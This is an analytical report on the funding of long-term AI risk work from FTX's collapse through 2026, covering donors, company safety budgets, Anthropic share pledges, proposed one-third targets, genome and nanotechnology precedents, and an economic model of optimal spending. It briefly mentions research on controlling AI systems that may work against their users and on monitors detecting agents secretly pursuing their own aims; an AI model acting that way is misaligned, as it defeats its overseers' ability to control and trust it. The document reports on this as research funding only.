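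FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's leaders had resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Recipients who expected installments received only part of their money. The news organization ProPublica, for example, had received only the first installment of a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's foundations when the rest was put on hold.

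Some recipients also had to return money, especially if they had received it after August 11, in the three months before the bankruptcy. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Anthropic did not have to repay FTX's investment, because the managers of the bankruptcy could sell the shares, whereas a grant left them with nothing to sell.

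The Centre for Effective Altruism had foreseen part of the danger, listing the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings with the British charity regulator. But a charity can do little to reduce that risk when few people are willing to fund its work, and turning down FTX's money would have meant doing less from the start.

Tallinn did the most to replace FTX's funding for AI safety. His fund gave $30 million in 2023, about as much as the Future Fund had given in its six months of grants and more than his own fund had given in the previous four years. Open Philanthropy gave another $46 million that year. The field survived the loss of one of its largest donors, but it became even more dependent on the two that remained. Individual projects could still fail, because the new money did not necessarily go to the groups that had lost FTX's support.

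### Estimates of yearly spending

Nobody kept an official count of spending on long-term AI risk, and the available estimates measure different things.

| Year | Estimate ($ million) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | Spending by groups working explicitly on AI risk |
| 2015 | 3.3 | Same |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Same |
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast) | Same |
| 2019 | about 40 | Effective altruists' spending on AI safety |
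| 2020 | 10–50 | All spending on reducing AI risk |

The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from AI Impacts, which added up the budgets of organizations trying to reduce the risk from machines more intelligent than people. If a group worked only partly on AI risk, AI Impacts estimated the relevant share of its budget. It counted money when researchers spent it rather than when donors awarded it. For FLI's grants, it assumed that researchers spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Musk's promise, the biggest funding news of 2015, therefore adds nothing to that year's total.

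The 2019 estimate comes from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and relies on Open Philanthropy's grant database. The range for 2020 comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and its upper end is five times its lower end. *An Overview* cites both.

Counting grants by the year donors awarded them makes spending look more uneven than it was. Open Philanthropy's awards for technical safety work peaked at about $82 million in 2021, but that total included all $11 million of a five-year grant to the Berkeley center.

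The largest gap in these estimates is spending by companies. AI Impacts assumed that each safety researcher at Google DeepMind, Google Brain or OpenAI cost $300,000 a year, and estimated their number from conversations. *An Overview* later multiplied the likely size of each company's safety team by the cost per employee, which it put at roughly twice the salary. Its estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small London company, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is for 2023, but companies' safety teams were probably already a large part of the field by 2022.

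Universities' own contribution is even harder to estimate. The same analysis puts it at anywhere from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much general research on reliable software and machine learning counts as AI safety. The growth from 2014 to 2019 is too large to be explained by these problems alone, but none of the totals is precise.

### Did a few donors set the agenda?

Critics objected that a handful of rich people decided which dangers deserved attention, and that effective altruists were spending money on speculative catastrophes instead of current problems, such as biased face recognition software. After FTX collapsed, some also argued that the movement's focus on distant benefits made it easier to excuse present wrongdoing. Moskovitz himself wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behavior or given him a convenient excuse for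 it. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement who had advised the Future Fund, replied that fraud went against its principles.

A small circle of people chose the grants. Daniel Dewey, who helped run FLI's 2015 competition, went on to lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. The Future Fund gave $15 million to Longview, an organization that both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had advised. The grants may have been good, but researchers who disagreed with this circle had few other places to apply.

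It is much less clear that these donors took money from work on present harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted $583.5 million from nine donors to AI nonprofits of all kinds since 2015. According to AI Impacts, groups working on long-term risk spent about $20 million from 2015 to 2017. The measures and periods differ, but long-term risk was clearly a small part of AI philanthropy. FLI's first grants also paid for work on autonomous weapons and jobs, two issues that worried many of the same critics.

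The critics have a better case that long-term risk drew attention away from present harms. FHI was small, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and he briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. It is hard to know whether researchers on present harms would otherwise have been heard more, since public interest in one danger of AI can also lead to interest in others.

The donors' main defense was that almost nobody else would fund the work. MIRI's failure to win any grants in 2013 supports this, as do the $100 million in applications for Musk's $6 million, although researchers often apply to several funders for the same project. Open Philanthropy was more cautious about its own grant to FLI, saying that some of the projects would probably have been funded elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have been.

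This is a good reason for rich donors to have funded the field, but it does not justify leaving the choice of projects to so few people. Public agencies could have brought in other reviewers, but they were slow to start funding the work. When the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money.

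## 2023 to 2026: who pays for work on long-term AI risk, and how much

After FTX collapsed, work on long-term AI risk depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million in 2023, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $30 million. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety within the year, and four other funders planned to give or direct at least $100 million each.

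Some of this growth comes from wider definitions. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the source of both 2023 figures, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $63.6 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year. McAleese counted grants for reducing the risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient counts technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people and supporting their organizations). Comparing McAleese's 2023 figure with Coefficient's 2026 forecast suggests 22-fold growth in three years. Coefficient's own figures rise from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and a forecast of more than $1 billion in 2026, a sixfold increase in two years.

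McAleese's total for all outside funders in 2024 is $111.2 million. It includes $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $10 million from the National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant program. The Fund reports giving $41 million that year, so McAleese probably left out its grants to other causes and also missed some relevant ones.

### What donors gave and what they plan to give

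Most of the figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a small online funding platform. Many are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

| Source | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Status of the 2026 figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351–409 | over 1,000 | Partly granted, rest forecast | Research, security, training; the higher 2025 figure includes some other catastrophic risks |
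| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Outside estimate | Broad: also biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target, since removed from its website | AI safety grants it recommends to donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | Plan | Broad: also AI welfare and non-AI causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | about 100 | Plan; over 60 raised by August | Safety and governance, mainly in Europe and Asia |
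| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended for grants | Mostly AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected from its first round | Mostly AI risk |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Outside estimate | Urgent gaps in AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Outside estimate | Academic safety research |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Partly granted | Small grants, career changes, new groups |
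| Frontier Model Forum's fund | over 5 | none announced | Winding down | Testing, misuse and AI agents |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 65 | about 65 | Approximate budget | Testing, misuse and security |

Excluding the last two rows, the 2025 figures total $510 million to $570 million, and the 2026 figures total about $1.85 billion. More than a third of the 2026 total consists of plans, targets and outside estimates for funders other than Coefficient.

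Even Coefficient's grants are hard to trace. By mid-October its public database listed about $287 million for 2026, well under a third of the amount it expected to commit. The database left out Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution aims to make research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) more rigorous. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, $108 million of the grant is base funding, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution meeting hiring targets and compute requirements.

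Many of the largest grants also cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Together they might spend about $58 million of this in a typical year, but Coefficient counts all $138 million when it commits the money. Spending on risk work in 2026 is therefore well below the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit, and grantees will still be paying salaries with some of that money in 2029.

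Coefficient attributes the increase to faster AI progress and to the new donations it expects from people who have become rich from AI. It wants organizations to have time to grow before that money arrives. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to attract leading mathematicians to AI safety 12 days after the first conversation with the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

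Staff time still limits how quickly Coefficient can give. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal by Coefficient's AI staff, said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire, the money would usually wait another year. A commenter who had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this puzzling and named five established groups that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some groups wanted other donors, while others were waiting for review or had extra projects that fell below its standard. The shortage of grantmakers therefore seems most serious for starting new organizations, which takes much more work than renewing a grant.

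### How independent are the donors?

The field still depends heavily on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient's money. Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of the donors' total in 2025, and would supply 54 percent in 2026 if the other donors carried out their plans. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, in which Tallinn was previously the only funder, and is one of the donors to Lightcone Commons.

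Longview mostly advises other wealthy donors, so its growth is better evidence that new donors are arriving. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reported that Longview expected to advise on more than $10 million that year. In 2025, Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety alone.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In June 2026 it said it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a program run by OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Across all its programs, including medicine, it had approved more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million by late September. The amount that goes to preventing loss of control over AI will probably be much smaller than $250 million, because the resilience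 program also covers disease outbreaks, hacking and AI's effects on young people.

The foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the value of OpenAI, so it has a reason to avoid funding work that might slow the company down. Some donors have tried to avoid this conflict of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient gives away the shares it receives when it invests in AI companies, normally to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it.

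New funders may also never give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of MIRI's early donor Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it had done so, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

Recipients' announcements can lead to double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five supporters of one research organization: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's fund. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to its funders' totals would count the same money twice. Adding up the funders' totals alone can also double count, since Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both gave money to the Forum's fund.

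### Governments and the industry's joint fund

The British government was the first to put a large sum into this work. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a task force on the most capable AI models. The task force later became the UK AI Security Institute. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists the institute's budget as about £50 million a year, or roughly $65 million, but this figure may be out of date. The institute tests whether people could lose control of leading models, but also whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so only part of its budget fits a strict definition of long-term risk work.

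The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for outside researchers. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the £27 million is not all British public spending. The fund does not publish how much each backer gave. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year at Nvidia's own valuation, and the researchers cannot spend it on salaries.

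American agencies have spent much less on AI safety than on AI as a whole. The National Science Foundation had a $20 million safety program for 2023 and 2024. The foundation and DARPA have since started another, AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for one year of research on understanding and controlling AI.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint AI Safety Fund through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in October 2023. The fund has received just over $10 million, some of it from charities and Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in awards to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. One project builds monitors to detect AI agents that are secretly pursuing their own aims. The fund announced no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026. By comparison, Anthropic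 alone spent $10 million on compute roughly every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why companies' own spending is the hardest to count

AI companies probably spend more on safety inside their own laboratories than they give to outsiders, but nobody outside the companies can say how much, partly because it is unclear what counts as safety spending. For example, OpenAI researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as safety research. To make a model follow instructions with this technique, companies have people rate its answers, then train it to produce answers that those people would rate highly. But the technique also turned models that only continued a piece of text into assistants that people would pay for.

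A company would have to do this training even if it cared only about sales, because customers don't want a disobedient assistant. The training can still be counted as safety work on the grounds that a model that ignores instructions would be dangerous. Some critics also argue that learning to steer models makes them more useful, which speeds up the development of dangerous ones. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can likewise serve both safety and commercial purposes, since it can help engineers find deception as well as ordinary faults.

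Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's safety and interpretability research has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value", and gives this as the reason for keeping the research in-house. A strict count would include only work that the company would not do for profit, but outsiders would have to guess which work that is.

Company accounts do not show safety spending separately. They report research and development as a whole, and none of the leading developers publishes a regular safety budget. According to Epoch AI, the final training of a model uses only a small share of a developer's research computing. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and one experiment can serve several purposes. In its stock market filing, Anthropic described its finances in great detail but, in Mowshowitz's view, played down both the danger from AI and its willingness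 to bear real costs for safety.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to controlling AI much more intelligent than people, over four years. A new "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to lead the work. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never received the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much compute alignment research received, before or after it dissolved the team.

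The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was one year's supply, a fifth of it spread evenly over four years would be 5 percent of the 2023 supply each year. If OpenAI's compute then tripled every year, reaching 27 times the 2023 level by 2026, the promised amount would be about 0.2 percent of that year's supply. A promise of 20 percent of each year's compute would have provided about a hundred times as much in 2026.

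Staff numbers are only slightly easier to find. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests 300 to 400 people. A plausible guess for the average salary in this field is $500,000. If each employee costs twice their salary, as McAleese assumed, the companies' safety staff would cost roughly $350 million a year, about ten times McAleese's 2023 estimate for four companies.

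Computing for safety research could easily cost more than the staff who do it. OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to spend about $43 billion on research computing in 2026, so each 1 percent that goes to safety experiments adds $430 million. Nobody has published evidence of the actual share, but if it were 5 percent, the two companies would spend $2.15 billion on computing for safety, and total company spending on safety, including staff, would be about $2.5 billion.

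### Anthropic's promised shares

Most of the new money that charities hope for would come from four separate pools of Anthropic stock, which has been publicly traded since November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports the terms and TechCrunch's estimates of the employees' pledges. All values below use the offering price of $83 a share.

| Pool | Value ($ billion) | Why the money may be slow to arrive |
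|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | 112 | Not legally binding; most shares locked for up to a year |
| Employees' pledged shares | about 20 | Most cannot sell or give them before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | about 46 | Depend on the employees' gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | No timetable for giving |

The founders' figure is simple to check. Each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*:

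7 × 240 million shares × $83 × 80 percent = $112 billion

A month before the offering, the same pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders had not promised any more shares since then. The filing calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give, how much at a time or to whom.

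About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee program. Anthropic adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. The match gives employees a strong reason to donate, but some of the money may be slow to reach working charities because it will go into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund is a wholly owned Anthropic company, not an independent charity, and Anthropic says it might, for example, pay for help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Since Anthropic keeps its safety research in the main company, there is little reason to expect much of the fund's $70 billion to go to work on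 long-term risk.

The four pools add up to about $248 billion. Anthropic's gifts so far suggest that much of this could go to causes other than long-term AI risk. The company has committed $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that helps charities use AI. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to a savings program for American children. According to Pollard, charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for gifts from Anthropic's employees.

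Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that people newly rich from AI may give sooner than earlier tycoons because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. He also said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's founders have more reason than most to fund work on AI risk, since they started the company out of concern about it. But they would face the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation if a good project threatened Anthropic's business. Their gifts would also shrink if AI stocks fell, as the FTX Future Fund's money disappeared when FTX collapsed.

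### From $311 billion of assets to $1 billion of work

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) tries to estimate how much might reach AI safety in a strict sense. Its estimate is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it predates Anthropic's share offering.

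It starts with $310.7 billion in three pools: the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($221.5 billion), the Anthropic founders' wealth ($78.3 billion) and the employees' wealth ($10.9 billion). The main calculation excludes the employees' wealth, as well as the Public Benefit Fund, which was not part of the $310.7 billion. It then adjusts for the time before the owners can sell their shares, the transfer of the money to charitable organizations, the fraction these organizations pay out each year, and the fraction of those payments that goes to AI safety.

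In the middle scenario, $6.84 billion a year is left from 2028 on, up from $0.41 billion in 2027. The founders supply $3.68 billion of this and the OpenAI Foundation $3.17 billion. The founders provide more from a smaller pool because they contribute 4.7 percent of it each year, compared with 1.4 percent for the foundation. The total depends heavily on what the seven founders decide to support. The increase in 2028 also requires OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to become easy to sell at about the same time.

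The field's people and organizations could use an estimated $0.92 billion well in 2028, or 13 percent of the money available. Donors would have to hold back the rest or spend it on expanding the field. About $20 billion would build up by 2032, and the field could not use a full year's $6.84 billion until 2033.

Two of these numbers already look out of date. At the offering price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion instead of $78.3 billion. If everything else stayed the same, their contribution would rise to about $5.3 billion a year and the total to about $8.4 billion. The estimate of what the field can use also starts too low, with $220 million received in 2025, less than half of what donors reported giving. Applying the same 4.2-fold growth to $540 million, the middle of the donors' range, gives about $2.3 billion in 2028.

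With those corrections, donors could offer more than three times what the field could use in 2028. But the correction for the share price is much less certain than the one for the field's size, because the founders could give most of their money to other causes or change their minds. None of the $112 billion counts as spending on AI risk until they make grants.

### Risk work as a share of AI spending

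A low estimate for 2026 includes only grants that outsiders can identify. Coefficient's database lists $287 million, and the three large grants missing from it add about $188 million, counting only the base funding for Resolution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round adds $63 million and Manifund's platform adds $7 million. The total is about $550 million, excluding funding from governments and companies. Some of this money will pay for work in later years, so less than the total will be spent in 2026.

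A high estimate accepts all the donors' plans at face value, adds about $100 million for governments and uses the $2.5 billion guess for companies:

$1.85 billion + $0.1 billion + $2.5 billion = about $4.5 billion

| Compared with | Amount ($ billion) | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | 65 | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| Corporate investment in AI worldwide, 2025 | 582 | 0.09% | 0.8% |
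| Capital spending on AI worldwide, 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.45% |

Research spending is the fairest comparison, because most risk work is research or supports it. The $65 billion leaves out Google, Meta and every other developer, so the percentages in that row are too high. If the whole American industry spends $150 billion on AI research, a possible but unconfirmed total, the range falls to between 0.4 and 3 percent. The percentages in the corporate investment row are also too high, because they compare 2026 funding for risk work with 2025 investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised about $300 billion in 2026. Capital spending gives the smallest share, mostly because it includes data centers that serve customers.

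The high estimate depends mainly on the guess about how much of companies' computing goes to safety experiments. It assumes 5 percent of research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, which puts safety at 6.9 percent of their research spending. That share would fall to about 4 percent if the experiments took 1 percent of research computing, and rise to about 17 percent if they took 20 percent. If a company published this figure and its definition of safety, that would narrow the range more than any new count of grants could.

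The share of AI papers about safety is a second measure, one that does not depend on budgets. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this share was about 2 percent from 2017 to 2022. They counted work on making ordinary systems reliable, so the share about long-term risk was smaller. The estimate also predates the recent growth in both safety funding and AI research.

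The number of papers is a poor measure of effort, because a short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment that used millions of dollars of computing. Companies also keep much of their work on new models secret but have good reasons to publish safety research, which can make safety look like a larger share of their work than it is. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, which counts companies' publications, warns that the number of papers may have little to do with how much a company invests in safety.

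## Is the share for long-term risk large enough?

Funding for work on long-term risk equals between 0.8 and 6.9 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on research. People who want more funding have proposed a fixed share of research budgets, pointed to other sciences that set money aside for their own dangers, or compared the cost of reducing the risk with the value of the lives at stake. These arguments lead to very different targets, and a funder must also consider how much good the next dollar would do.

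### The call for one-third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in 2024, sets the best-known target. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

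They give several reasons. Only 1 to 3 percent of AI papers are about safety. Making models larger does not solve the hardest safety problems and may worsen some of them, because a more capable system is better at producing false but convincing answers. Developers still have to test large models by trial and error, since they don't understand how the models work inside. Finally, the authors think that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

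These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show that the share should be a third rather than a tenth or a half. The paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. But if the other two-thirds went to capabilities, capabilities would still get twice as much. The paper has no estimate of what the necessary research would cost or how far it would reduce the risk.

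A third of the roughly $65 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending on research in 2026 would be about $22 billion. That is five times the high estimate of all spending on long-term risk and forty times the low one. The gap for long-term risk alone is smaller, because the proposed third also covers work on bias, ordinary reliability, and defenses against cyberattacks and influence campaigns.

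Companies could also meet the target by relabeling work they already do, such as training models to follow instructions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a regulator can see how much computing a laboratory uses, and a cloud provider can see whether a job is training or inference. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A one-third rule would therefore need an agreed definition and an outside auditor.

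Unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute, though, a fixed share would grow with the budget.

### What earlier set-asides achieved

The Human Genome Project was the first large American science program to reserve part of its budget for studying its own effects. James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the plan at a press conference in 1988. The history of eugenics, including forced sterilization in the United States, gave people good reason to fear the misuse of genetic information.

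*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces the program's funding. NIH first set aside 3 percent of its genome budget for the program and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. The Energy Department, the other main sponsor, set aside 3 percent after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum at NIH. By late 1999 the two agencies had spent about $76 million on the program.

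Dolan and colleagues credit this research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the Supreme Court's ruling against Myriad Genetics, which had patented human genes. The research also led to better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. Dolan and colleagues work in the field that the program funds, and other people also campaigned for these changes, so nobody can say how much would have happened without the money. But almost nobody researched the social effects of new technologies before the program, and now the field has trained specialists.

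The program had much more trouble staying independent. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned book on the genetics of behavior. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the program's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference. Her temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, said it was absurd to spend 95 percent on gene sequencing and 5 percent on studying its consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?" The rest of the group resigned after an outside review, and the advisory groups that followed had less influence on policy.

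Watson may never have wanted an effective critic. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as later saying that the program "kept us from being attacked". The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the program did too little to steer the research itself and could not criticize the project freely from inside. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes the same 5 percent for research on deliberately altering the climate, but would give the money to independent researchers.

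American nanotechnology research is a closer precedent because its safety money paid for studies of physical harm. The field deals with materials a few billionths of a meter across, some of which may be toxic. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, covers the early years. The later figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

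| Budget year | Spending on safety ($ million) | Share of federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 38 | under 5% |
| 2010 | 90 | about 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, White House request | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The figures from 2024 on are for "responsible development", a wider category than safety research, so the true decline is probably steeper. The 2026 request would cut the program by about a third from the year before and responsible development by more than two-thirds. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health would lose all of its nanotechnology funding. Congress protected the genome program's share by law, but each agency decides how much of its nanotechnology funding goes to safety.

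The 5 percent was hard to interpret, even at its peak. GAO reviewed projects from 2010 that were counted as safety research, and for 18 percent of them it could not tell whether safety was the main purpose. The government's research strategy had no targets for measuring progress and no full estimate of what the necessary work would cost. GAO warned that without this information, it might be hard to judge whether spending matched the need.

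Other countries chose similar shares for the social side of genetics. The Netherlands reserved 4 and later 5 percent, and some Norwegian programs reserved 2 to 5 percent. They most likely copied one another, because none of the figures came from an estimate of the problem's size.

Five percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research spending would be $3.3 billion, which is within the range of estimates for current risk spending, so the precedents don't show that AI's share is unusually low. But they may set too low a standard, since neither program had to make the technology itself controllable. Developers can't obey a law requiring them to keep control of their AI systems unless somebody knows how to do it, whereas a law against genetic discrimination can work without any new knowledge of genes.

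### What would it be worth to reduce the risk?

Economists approach the question by asking what people would pay to be safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be justified, though Jones does not claim that the response to Covid was the right size.

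The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is what people actually pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. US agencies put it at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income a year, provided the money would remove the whole risk.

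Jones then allows for the fact that money might not work well. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. The remaining risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × exp(−α × x)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The best amount to spend is the one at which the safety gained from another dollar is worth as much to a person as the consumption given up for it.

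The table shows Jones's results when one baseline assumption changes at a time. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumptions | Best spending (share of GDP, every year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
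| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation the size of today's counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The optimal spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Most of the runs with zero spending combined a low risk with spending that would have done little to reduce it.

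These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. With GDP per head of $85,000, spending 15.8 percent for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and reduce the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate the cost. If both cover ten years, then in the baseline case the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The other results use the same formula, so they are probably too high as well.

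The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is larger. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year would be about right for an initial risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent, and about 8 percent would be right for a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and whose average estimate was above 10 percent. Jones's conclusion still follows if those estimates are accepted, but with a 1 percent risk it follows only if safety work is much more effective than the baseline assumes.

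### A simplified illustration

A simpler calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much depends on effectiveness. Suppose that everyone faces a risk *d* of dying from AI each year, and that spending a share *s* of GDP lowers it to d × exp(−a × s). A life is worth *V* years of GDP per head. The total yearly loss, counting both the money and the expected deaths, is:

s + V × d × exp(−a × s)

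This is smallest when one more dollar of spending saves exactly a dollar's worth of lives, which gives:

s = ln(V × a × d) ÷ a

If V × a × d is below 1, even the first dollar spent costs more than it saves, and the best share is zero. If each life is valued at about $10 million, V is roughly 110. If spending 1 percent of GDP halves the risk, a is 69.3. The middle column uses that value of a, and the other columns assume that halving the risk costs ten times as much or a tenth as much.

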